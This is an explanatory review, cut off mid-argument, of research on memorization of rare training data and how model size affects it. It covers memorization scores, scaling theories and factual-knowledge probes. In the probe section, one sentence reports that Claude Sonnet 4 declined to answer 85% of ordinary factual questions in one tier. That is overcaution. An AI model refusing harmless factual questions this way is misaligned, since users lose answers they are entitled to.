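Memorization can be useful even where no theorem shows that it is necessary. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, by Zhou, Ma and Ge, studies a linear model in which each example contains a few features and the label is a weighted sum of them, plus noise. Feature frequencies follow a power law. If these frequencies fall steeply enough, most examples contain at most one rare feature, so the model can learn that feature's weight from a single example. For example, if the common features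 contribute 5 to a label of 9, the rare one must contribute the other 4.

The model can then handle combinations of rare features that never appeared together in training. For a combination of t features that each appeared once, the expected squared error is at most about t times the variance of the label noise. A thousand such features form about 500,000 pairs, so each feature can matter in many more situations than its frequency suggests.

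Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in neural networks that add three handwritten digits. They inserted characters from other alphabets into the training data, with exactly one example of each character, and tested the networks on sums containing two of these characters. Networks did well if they had memorized the training data and processed each image separately before combining the results. Networks that processed all three images as one did much worse, and so did networks with weight decay strong enough to prevent memorization. Strong weight decay may also have impaired other learning, so the weight decay comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorization.

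In these experiments, the model reuses the value of a rare item and does not need to reproduce the example that the item came from.

### From these tasks to language

Some text does resemble the random strings in the next-symbol task. Nothing else in the training data predicts a person's phone number, so a model can predict its digits only by storing them. If the number appears only once, there is also no way to tell from the training data whether it will ever be useful.

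In most prose, though, the groups aren't independent. Sentences on unrelated subjects share grammar, vocabulary and facts about the world, so a model can predict much of a rare passage from other text. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu connect their theorems to language models by arguing that a model's internal representations of text form clusters, many of them rare. If so, a model may need to retain many features of a rare passage, but not necessarily its exact words.

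The theorems also apply to learners with close to the lowest possible error, which fluent writing doesn't require. A model that had never stored a particular ten-digit phone number would lose about 33 bits each time the number came up, but its other sentences would be just as fluent. The theorems show that memorization can be necessary for the best possible predictions, to a degree that depends on the task and on how much data the learner has, but not that a model has to store text word for word to write well.

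## What image classifiers memorize as they grow

If rare examples are worth memorizing, as the long-tail argument claims, a classifier should get many training photographs right only because it trained on them. Training on some of these photographs should also make it much more accurate on one or two similar new ones. Feldman and Zhang ran the first direct test of the argument in 2020 by looking for such photographs.

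### Images that help other images

Feldman and Zhang estimated leave-one-out scores by training many models, each on a random 70% of the data. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (50,000 tiny photographs in 100 classes) and 4,000 on MNIST (handwritten digits).

The same models also show how much a training image i helps with a test image j:

influence of i on j = P(correct label for j | trained with i) - P(correct label for j | trained without i)

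Removing the 32% of ImageNet's training images with memorization scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The random selection would have included about a third of the memorized images, so the comparison understates how much more useful those images are than the rest.

They then searched for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

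| Dataset | Pairs | Test images helped | Share of test set | Helped by only one training image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

In CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nearly nine in ten of the test images that memorization helped depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts for singletons. MNIST has few such pairs of training and test images because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Average memorization scores are also lowest for MNIST. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) reports 0.01 for MNIST, 0.08 for photographs of house numbers and 0.23 for CIFAR-10.

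In CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images they had helped the model classify fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Memorizing these training images therefore helped with a few similar pictures and hardly any others.

### Limits of the test

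Part of the benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. When the influence was above 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike but weren't from the same series.

Training on 70% of the data also changes what the score measures. Suppose a training image has one near-duplicate, and a model gets it right if it trained on either copy. The true leave-one-out score is zero, because the other copy stays in the training set. But a random 70% of the data omits the other copy 30% of the time, so the estimated score is about 0.3. These estimates can therefore count some images as memorized even though deleting them from the full dataset would not affect whether the model gets them right.

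The experiment also removes whole images, while the theorem concerns learners that train on an image but fail to fit its label. Such a learner might still get something useful from the image, so the accuracy lost by removing images is only a rough estimate of how much memorizing their labels helps.

Feldman and Zhang tried to reduce the computation needed for the estimates by training one network on all of CIFAR-100 and then retraining only its last layer on random subsets. They found only 38 images with scores above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had evidently already placed the unusual images close to others with the same label, so most of the memorization happens before the last layer. Computation is still a constraint, and *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which compares memorization across scientific image collections, tests only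 the hardest 5% of training examples.

### The same test on text

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) ran a similar test on three text classification tasks. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and sort questions and answers by topic.

The researchers used self-influence instead of retraining the model. Self-influence estimates from the model's gradients how much the probability of an example's label would change if the example counted slightly less in training. The formula assumes a loss function with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have. They checked the method on CIFAR-10, where removing the highest-scoring images again reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

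The most memorized reviews were unusual. In the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, an average of 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% for all negative reviews. One review praised a film's "tremendous promise" before condemning it, and the praise was the part the model had to memorize most. Removing the most memorized 30% of reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. In the other two tasks, removing memorized examples also did more harm than removing random ones.

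This supports the theory, but less directly than the image experiments do. Zheng and Jiang did not look for individual training examples that help with individual test examples, and they trained only the last few layers of a model already trained on other text.

### Scores in larger networks

Neither study varied model size systematically. *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) varied it while holding the data fixed, training 400 networks of each size on random 70% subsets. Most of the networks were ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers whose names give the number of layers. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100.

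| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-8 | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| ResNet-14 | 82% | 65% | 17 |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 67% | 23 |
| ResNet-32 | 98% | 69% | 29 |
| ResNet-44 | 100% | 71% | 29 |
| ResNet-56 | 100% | 71% | 29 |
| ResNet-110 | 100% | 73% | 27 |

The average memorization score is roughly equal to the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on unseen images. Small networks can't fit all their training labels, so at first extra layers raise training accuracy faster than accuracy on unseen images, and the average score rises. If accuracy on unseen images keeps improving after training accuracy reaches 100%, the average score falls.

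A larger classifier can fit every label and still memorize fewer of them than a smaller one, because it can predict more of them from other images. On CIFAR-100, the average memorization score rose with model size up to ResNet-20 and then fell slightly. The gap in the table peaks later, perhaps because a network can fit 70% of the data more easily than all of it. On ImageNet, the average score kept rising with size, since even the largest network tested could not fit all the labels.

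A lower leave-one-out score doesn't mean that the network stores less about the image. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* compares these scores with how accurately a network can learn random labels for the same images. The two measures did not correlate on CIFAR-100. The researchers argue that the leave-one-out score in effect measures generalization, that is, whether the network could have predicted the label without the example. Larger networks could therefore have lower scores while storing more bits about their training data.

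### Images that become more or less memorized

As networks grew, more images had memorization scores near 0 and more had scores near 1, which the average doesn't show. The next table shows four CIFAR-100 images that ResNet-20 could already fit. The probabilities must come from networks that hadn't trained on the image, since those that had would give its label. If training on the image makes the network certain of the label, the memorization score is 1 minus the probability shown.

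| Label in the dataset | Probability of that label, ResNet-20 | Probability of that label, ResNet-110 | Implied change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.14 |
| Bowl | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.66 to 0.13 |
| Willow tree | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.80 |
| Telephone | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 to 0.91 |

The first two pictures are difficult but correctly labeled. The smaller network often mistook the plain for a caterpillar and the bowl for a clock, while the larger one usually recognized them. In the other two, the label is only one of several reasonable answers. The larger network tended to answer "forest" for the willow tree and "television" for the telephone. Because it generalized better, it was less likely to predict the dataset's label from other examples, so it had to memorize that label. Lukasik and colleagues found that many of the images with rising scores were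 ambiguous or mislabeled.

Lukasik and colleagues write in their abstract that larger models memorize most examples less, and they kept that statement in the version published in 2024. Their counts for CIFAR-100 don't support it. The share of examples whose memorization rises or falls depends on how large a change in score must be to count.

| Pattern as networks grow | Counting changes of 0.05 or more | Counting changes of 0.1 or more |
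| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 24% | 40% |
| Score rises | 18% | 30% |
| Score falls | 15% | 11% |
| Score rises, then falls | 32% | 19% |
| Other | 12% | 2% |

Fewer than half of the images had memorization scores that eventually fell, even counting those whose scores rose first. Some of the rising scores probably come from images that the smallest networks could not fit at all. A fairer summary is that, once networks can fit all their training labels, the average score falls slightly while a substantial minority of images become more memorized.

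These results also suggest that the long tail isn't fixed but depends on the size of the network. An image that is effectively a singleton for a small network may belong to a larger group for a big one, because the bigger network detects features that the image shares with others.

### When there is nothing to predict

If the labels are random, even a large network can't use other images to predict them. With labels drawn at random from ten classes, a network that fits them all has an average memorization score of about 0.9, whatever its size.

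Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 small networks from different initial parameters on the same randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but made confident, conflicting predictions on new ones. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed much less. An arbitrary label therefore seems to have no consistent effect on how networks label other images, whereas the memorized labels in Feldman and Zhang's experiment helped networks classify similar photographs.

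The width needed to fit the random labels grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images, so doubling the data required about 1.3 times the width. The number of parameters in such networks grows roughly with the square of the width, so doubling the data required about 1.7 times as many parameters, which is fairly close to proportional growth.

### Distillation

Developers often train a small "student" network to match the outputs of a larger "teacher", a technique called distillation. Lukasik and colleagues found that distillation reduces memorization and usually improves accuracy. With a ResNet-110 teacher, a ResNet-32 student's training accuracy fell from 98% to 95%, while its test accuracy rose from 69% to 73%.

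The teacher can be too large for the student. A ResNet-14 student's test accuracy dropped from 65% to 58% with the ResNet-110 teacher, but rose to 69% with a ResNet-56 teacher.

Of the images that the ResNet-32 student memorized less after distillation, 97% have memorization scores that rise with network size in ordinary training. Many of these images are ambiguous or mislabeled, so the result is compatible with the long-tail theory, which doesn't predict a benefit from memorizing a wrong label when similar images reveal the right one. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that not memorizing these images leaves the student more capacity for others. But the teacher had memorized its training labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a student could reach this accuracy if no network had memorized anything.

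Distilled language models seem to memorize a different kind of example. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the best predictor of whether a Pythia student model memorized a text was how much a standard compression program could shorten it. Student models were more likely to memorize texts that were more compressible.

### Pretrained vision models

Few later studies have tested these findings. In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues cite only Feldman and Zhang's experiments and those of Zheng and Jiang as empirical validation of the theory. Nobody appears to have repeated Lukasik and colleagues' comparison with large pretrained vision models.

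The closest evidence comes from *Captured by Captions* (2025), a study of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. It uses a different score, which compares a model trained on an image and its caption with one that wasn't. The average score was 0.438 for the "Base" model and 0.457 for the larger "Large" model, a small difference between only two sizes. Images with wrong captions scored 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the others, which fits the earlier finding that classifiers memorize mislabeled images most. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) also found more memorization in larger networks when they learned from unlabeled images.

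### Memorizing the exceptions to a misleading rule

A network can also memorize examples that it could have predicted by learning a better rule. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied data in which an irrelevant feature usually gives the right answer. One task was to tell blond from non-blond people in CelebA photographs, where few of the blond people are men. Another was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where most waterbirds appeared against water. The researchers gave small groups, such as blond men, extra weight in training so that every group counted equally.

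Larger models had lower average error on new images but did worse on the rare groups. The narrowest CelebA network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Networks wide enough to label every training image correctly misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, blond men, in testing.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to learn solutions that require less memorization. In one of their simulations, 300 of the 3,000 training examples are exceptions to the misleading rule, so a model that follows that rule has to memorize 300 examples. A model that follows the correct rule has to memorize about 480, because that rule relies on a noisier signal, which gives the wrong answer for about 16% of examples under the simulation's settings. The largest models had an error rate of about 55% on the worst group, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.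 When the groups were the same size, the misleading rule had 1,500 exceptions, and larger models no longer did worse.

They also prove a version of this for linear classifiers with many extra noise features. Such a classifier can memorize an example by adding a component to its weights that affects almost no other example, which makes the weight vector longer. Among all the solutions that fit the data with a fixed margin, training leads to the one with the shortest weight vector. For constants a, b and c, the squared lengths satisfy

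misleading rule: squared length ≤ a + b × number of exceptions

correct rule: squared length ≥ c × number of training examples

If exceptions are rare enough, the misleading rule gives a shorter vector.

Unlike singletons, the blond men form a group with many training examples, so a network could have learned a rule that covers them. Memorizing them individually did little to help the network classify new blond men, whereas in Feldman's theory each memorized example helps with the rest of its group. Sagawa and colleagues did not measure leave-one-out scores, so "memorize" here means fitting the training images in a way that fails on similar new ones.

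Large networks did much better when the researchers discarded most of the common examples, so that a network that followed the correct rule had fewer noisy examples to memorize. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA had an error rate of 15.1% on its worst group, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data.

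## How much of the accuracy gained from scale comes from rare material

Larger models do better than smaller ones on rare facts and rare skills. They also do better on common material, which comes up far more often, so the tail isn't necessarily the main source of their advantage. To find out, researchers would have to sort what a model predicts by how often it occurs in training, and then add up the improvement in each group:

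total improvement = sum over groups of (share of test data × fall in loss on that group)

Suppose rare items make up 1% of the test data, and a larger model saves 3 bits on each of them but only 0.02 bits on each of the others. The rare items then contribute 0.03 bits to the average improvement and the common ones about 0.02, so the rare items account for 60% of the gain.

The gain comes "mostly from the tail" if groups below a stated frequency account for more than half of this total. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown by frequency for the facts, skills or subpopulations that a language model learns. The closest figures are for text sorted by the frequency of single words.

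### Splitting the improvement by word frequency

*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) reports the average loss of several Pythia and OLMo 2 models, and the share of that loss that falls on the 2,500 most common words, which make up about three-quarters of ordinary web text. Multiplying the two figures gives the part of each model's loss that comes from common words. Comparing this part across models gives a rough split of the improvement between common and rarer words. Losses are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

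| Models compared | Fall in average loss | Part from the 2,500 most common words | Part from all other words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 160 million to 1 billion | 1.81 | 18% | 82% |
| Pythia, 1 billion to 6.9 billion | 0.25 | 70% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion to 7 billion | 0.23 | 57% | 43% |

The first row doesn't fit Kim's conclusion that larger models improve on common words while "effectively ignoring" the loss on rare ones. It is also suspect because the loss falls seven times as much as in the second row, though both rows cover a six- to sevenfold increase in size. The smallest model may have done unusually badly on this test data.

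In the other two rows, common words supply more than half of the gain. The remaining words make up about a quarter of the text but supply 30–43% of the gain. These percentages are imprecise because a one-point error in a single model's share of loss would move them by about ten points.

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, also found larger gains on rare words while studying why larger models are worse than small ones at predicting how long people take to read each word. They divided observations from stories, newspaper editorials and other texts with reading-time data into fifths by word frequency. Across four model families, the difference in average loss between small and large models was greatest in the rarest fifth. Since the groups are of equal size, that fifth must account for more than a fifth of the improvement.

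Pythia models of all sizes learned common words first and had similar losses until about 1,000 training steps. From step 2,000 the larger models had lower losses, and by the end of training the gap was widest for rare words. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) likewise found that the losses of larger models follow word frequency less closely.

However, rare words are a poor proxy for rare facts. The year a small museum opened is a rare fact made of common digits. An unusual surname is a rare word, but a model can predict it easily if it appeared two sentences earlier. Oh and colleagues tested the role of earlier text by giving Pythia models only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens before each rare word. This hurt the larger models more, so part of their advantage on rare words came from making better use of the preceding text.

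### Scaling laws from a long list of skills

Scaling laws describe the finding that loss falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters or training examples. Several theories try to explain them by attributing the whole benefit of scale to rare material.

The simplest theory is about data, not model size. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyzes a learner that only memorizes. It stores the label of every item it has seen and fails on every item it hasn't. If item i has frequency θ_i, the expected error after n examples is

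error = sum of θ_i × (1 - θ_i)^n

Each term is the chance that an item was absent from all n examples and then comes up next. If frequencies are proportional to i^-(α+1), the error falls as n^-(α/(1+α)). With α = 1, four times as much data halves the error. Most of the error comes from items with frequencies around 1/n, the same items that make memorizing singletons worthwhile in Feldman's theorem.

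A learner that cannot generalize can therefore produce a smooth scaling law. Hutter also shows that frequencies with a much shorter tail still give a power law, although error then falls as fast as 1/n. The slow improvement of real models, rather than the power law itself, points to a long tail.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply a similar idea to model size. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a method such as addition, and a model either has it or doesn't. The scaling law follows in three steps.

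1. The k-th most useful quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to k^-(α+1).
2. Each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, and models learn the most useful ones first. A model with N parameters therefore learns the first N/C.
3. The avoidable loss is proportional to the total frequency of the quanta the model lacks, which falls as N^-α.

The researchers measured an α of about 0.083 in Pythia models. Taken at face value, that implies an extremely long tail. By their formula, a model that had learned the million most useful quanta would still lack the one it needed about 30% of the time, and a model that had learned the billion most useful would lack the one it needed 17% of the time.

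In this theory, all of the gain from additional parameters comes from the tail, because every new quantum is rarer than those the model already has. The theory assumes this, so it can't count as evidence for it. It also doesn't imply that larger models improve by storing examples, since many quanta could be general skills.

The researchers built an artificial task where the theory holds. It had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to say whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly above a certain size, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average over all subtasks was a smooth scaling curve.

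The pattern was less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped abruptly at one model size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. They suggest that predicting tokens of the second kind draws on many quanta. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any curve could be the sum of enough small steps.

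*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model accurately predicts the effect of parameter count on loss but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the model to training on repeated data. More passes over the same text add no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is.

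Scaling may have explanations other than a list of separate skills. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) keeps the Zipf frequencies but derives scaling from a general bottleneck in how a model represents words. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law scaling on random walks over graphs, even though that data had no explicit power law. A smooth scaling curve is therefore weak evidence that the improvement comes from rare items.

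### Which features a small model gives up

The quanta model assumes that models learn the most useful things first. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives this order in a simple setting and studies how training produces it.

They begin with a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

With unlimited data, the last term vanishes but A/N^α remains, so a small model's loss can't fall below a floor set by its size. The researchers use exponents of about 0.46 for parameters and 0.51 for data. With these exponents, the formula implies that a compute-optimal model has lower loss than any model less than about a quarter of its size, however long the smaller one trains. This assumes that the formula holds with unlimited data, which nobody can check.

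To see what the smaller model misses, they train networks on a mixture of tasks. Each task has a frequency and a set of features, and each feature has a strength, which is the amount of loss on that task that a model avoids by representing it. A network of width N can represent N features in total, shared among all the tasks. The utility of a feature is

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

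They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utilities.

In a simple example, a common task makes up 85% of the data and a rare one makes up 15%. Each has four features, with strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1. A feature's utility is its strength times its task's share of the data, so the utilities are 6.8, 3.4, 1.7 and 0.85 for the common task, and 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 for the rare one.

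| Width | Features kept | Loss on common task | Loss on rare task | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 common | 7 | 15 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 3 common | 1 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3 common, 1 rare | 1 | 7 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4 common, 1 rare | 0 | 7 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 4 common, 2 rare | 0 | 3 | 0.45 |

The network of width 3 does no better on the rare task than if it had learned nothing about it. It has more than enough capacity to learn that task's strongest feature, but uses that capacity for the common task. At width 4, the rare task's strongest feature takes priority over the common task's weakest one, because a feature's utility depends on its strength as well as its frequency.

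The example also shows why rare material may not account for a fixed share of the gain. All of the improvement between widths 1 and 3 is on the common task, while 68% of the improvement between widths 3 and 6 is on the rare task. Under this rule, rare material's share depends on which two sizes are compared, and it tends to grow once models have learned the common material.

### Why common tasks overwrite rare ones

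The ranking rule describes the best possible network, but not how training finds a feature that a network seldom needs. Huang and colleagues argue that this depends on interference from the common tasks.

Training changes a network only where it still makes errors. If a network has learned most of what a common task requires, that task produces weak gradients (the signals that determine each update). The researchers prove a limit on their size:

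common-task gradient ≤ 2 × √(highest common utility × total common utility not yet learned)

In the example, this limit is 8.3 when the network has learned two of the common features, 4.8 when it has learned three, and zero when it has learned all four. A narrow network never learns all four. Its common task keeps generating strong updates, which overwrite whatever it has just learned about the rare task.

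A rare feature lasts only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest feature the network would keep when trained on the common tasks alone. At width 3, that weakest feature has a utility of 1.7, so the common task displaces the rare feature, whose utility is 1.2. At width 4, the weakest feature has a utility of 0.85, so the rare feature stays.

The researchers tested this by keeping a rare task out of training for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then putting many examples of it into one batch so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each such batch and lost it again before the next. Wide networks retained more of it and built on it each time. Longer gaps reduced how much of the rare task every network had learned by the end of training, but the reduction was much greater in narrow networks. Longer gaps hardly affected the common tasks.

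This may explain the finding that larger language models forget stored passages more slowly. However, the theory covers only linear networks and tasks that share no features. In language, training on common text may well help with a rare task, in which case the two would compete less.

### Teaching language models a rare task

The researchers then trained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and added tasks that such text would not contain. For one task, they picked 100 tokens at random and gave them a secret order. Each example showed two of the tokens and the result of comparing them. In another task, the tokens stood for numbers, and the answer was their sum in modular arithmetic.

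Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the models trained on half of them. Across runs, the researchers varied how often these examples appeared, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a full run of about 50,000 batches would show each training example about once.

Larger models learned tasks that appeared less often in training. They also answered the held-out examples correctly, so they had learned the order of the tokens or the rule for adding them rather than just storing the training pairs. However, only larger models that saw the addition task fairly often went on to generalize.

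Spacing mattered here too. When the researchers inserted the same number of comparison examples in bunches, short gaps made little difference, but longer gaps of up to 100 batches raised the models' loss on the task.

They also measured interference directly, by checking how closely the updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, though it varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion model it was almost exactly 0. Ordinary text was therefore changing the small model's task-related neurons at random and leaving the larger model's mostly unchanged.

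This is the best controlled evidence that larger language models learn rare things that smaller ones miss, but it covers two artificial tasks and doesn't measure how much such tasks contribute to the gain on real text. Huang and colleagues don't claim that interference is the whole explanation, and they note that showing a model more examples of a task might be more efficient than enlarging the model.

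The models gained accuracy from a rare skill that they could apply to examples they had never seen, so the gain did not come only from storing examples. Remembering individual examples may still have helped them learn the skill. The researchers suggest that a model has to retain traces of scattered examples long enough to combine them into a rule.

### Rare facts and model size

A model usually can't work out a rare fact from a rule. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues linked models' ability to recall a fact to how often it appeared in their training data. Accuracy on rare facts rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size, and among the BLOOM models, size explained 98% of the variation in that accuracy. Alex Mallen and colleagues found the same year that models were unreliable on less popular facts.

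*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests the same relationship on a much larger scale. Bojie Li wrote 1,400 questions for it with the help of AI agents. Typical questions ask when a museum or university was founded, or what a particular computer scientist works on. The questions are sorted into seven tiers of difficulty using a ladder of six models. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's model answered it correctly and the model below did not. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six models could answer.

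Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation. The next table shows the increase in each tier.

| Tier | Model that defines it | Gain per tenfold increase in size, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
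| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

Most models already know the easy facts, and hardly any know the most obscure ones, so the gains are concentrated in between, with tiers 3 to 5 supplying 72% of the total. This figure does not measure the tail's share of the benefit of scale in ordinary use, because the test weights every tier equally, while people ask about well-known facts much more often.

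The results also suggest that a fact can be rare even when its subject is common. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them give the year it opened. For prominent places and institutions, models got 73% of names right but only 47% of founding years, compared with 30% and 26% for obscure ones.

### Objections to the probes

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis behind the first version of the paper and found two serious problems. That version subtracted points for wrong answers, but its code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess more. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers, often because two researchers shared a name.

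The corrections greatly changed the paper's size estimates for commercial models, reducing the one for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and replied that the method could not yet give reliable sizes for closed models. The revised version removes 89 faulty questions and the penalty for wrong answers, and estimates GPT-5.5 at between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters.

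The link between size and factual accuracy in open models holds up better. When Sturb and LawrenceC stopped raising negative scores to zero, the share of variation explained by size fell from 92% to 82%. With the revised scoring, it is 91%.

The probes have other weaknesses as evidence about the tail. The tiers are partly circular, because a question counts as harder when a smaller model fails it and a larger one succeeds. They do track obscurity to some extent, since the median researcher has 6,859 citations in tier 3 and 325 in tier 7. Larger models may also have trained on more text, so some of the effect of size could be an effect of data.

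Refusals also make cautious models look smaller than they are, because a refusal is scored the same as not knowing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Knowledge and reasoning

If size helps mostly by letting models store more facts, factual accuracy should depend on parameter count more than reasoning does. The probes are a good test of this because the models date from September 2023 to June 2026, when training methods improved a great deal. The table compares the probe results with published scores on other benchmarks. SimpleQA tests short factual answers, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are broad exams, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science problems.

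| Test | Open models | Variation explained by size | Change per month at a fixed size, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 91% | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | +1.99 |

A new model knows about as many obscure facts as an old one of the same size, but it is far better at science problems. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn the finding about facts by controlling for developer, model family and other factors, but it held every time. Better training can evidently substitute for size in reasoning, but so far not in recalling obscure facts.

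Letting a model reason before it answers had a similarly uneven effect. Across 30 pairs of models, it raised accuracy on the probes by an average of 2.3 points. The benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7. Reasoning seems to help a model retrieve a fact it has partly stored, but it can't supply a fact the model hasn't stored.

Most other comparisons agree that knowledge gains more from size than reasoning does. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), knowledge kept improving as models grew, while the benefit of reasoning improved little beyond about 8 billion parameters. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that knowledge scores rise more reliably with size within each model family. It presents this finding as only descriptive, because larger models often differ from smaller ones in their training too. According to *Finding the Minimal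 Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025), Nicholas Roberts and colleagues concluded in 2025 that knowledge tasks benefit more from extra parameters and reasoning tasks more from extra data.

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports that knowledge does not improve with scale the way procedural abilities do. This finding is hard to reconcile with the steady rise in probe results across 93 models, and may be specific to the models and tasks tested.

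Size still matters for reasoning. Scores on GPQA Diamond rise with model size, though less predictably. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) argues that scale changes how models represent the steps of reasoning, and that the same ninefold increase in parameters has very different effects in different subjects. Image classifiers also show gains that extra memorization can't explain. The larger CIFAR-100 networks that Lukasik and colleagues trained kept improving on new images while memorizing slightly less on average.

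The division between knowledge and reasoning differs from the one between rare and common material. Some knowledge is common, such as the capital of France, and OLMo models learned a comparison task that was rare but wasn't a stored fact. A finding that knowledge benefits most from size is therefore evidence for the importance of rare material only to the extent that the added knowledge is rare. The knowledge added in the probes was mostly rare, but the probes were designed to test knowledge of obscure things.

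### Looking facts up instead

A model can also answer questions about rare facts by searching a collection of documents. Mallen and colleagues found that this worked for less popular facts that models failed to recall from memory. A small model with a search tool could therefore match a larger one on questions where the larger model's advantage is stored knowledge. Storing rare facts does improve accuracy, but developers don't necessarily need more parameters to get that improvement.

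Search is less useful for rare skills. In the OLMo experiment, a table of all 5,000 training examples would contain none of the held-out pairs that the larger models answered correctly. To get those right, a model would still have to work out the order of the tokens from the examples it found.

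## What stored exceptions cost in description length

Larger models recall more rare facts. Whether this makes them less simple depends on how one measures simplicity. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data, including whatever the model fails to predict.

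The most direct version is the two-part code. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same pictures, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob a model, then the extra information he needs to recover every label exactly:

description length = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

The second term is the model's total loss on the data, measured in bits.

### A rule with 10,000 exceptions

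If one million pictures are split evenly among ten classes, each label takes log2 10, or 3.32 bits, without a model. If a rule takes 100,000 bits to write down and gets 99% of the labels right, Alice still has to correct the other 10,000 labels, in two steps.

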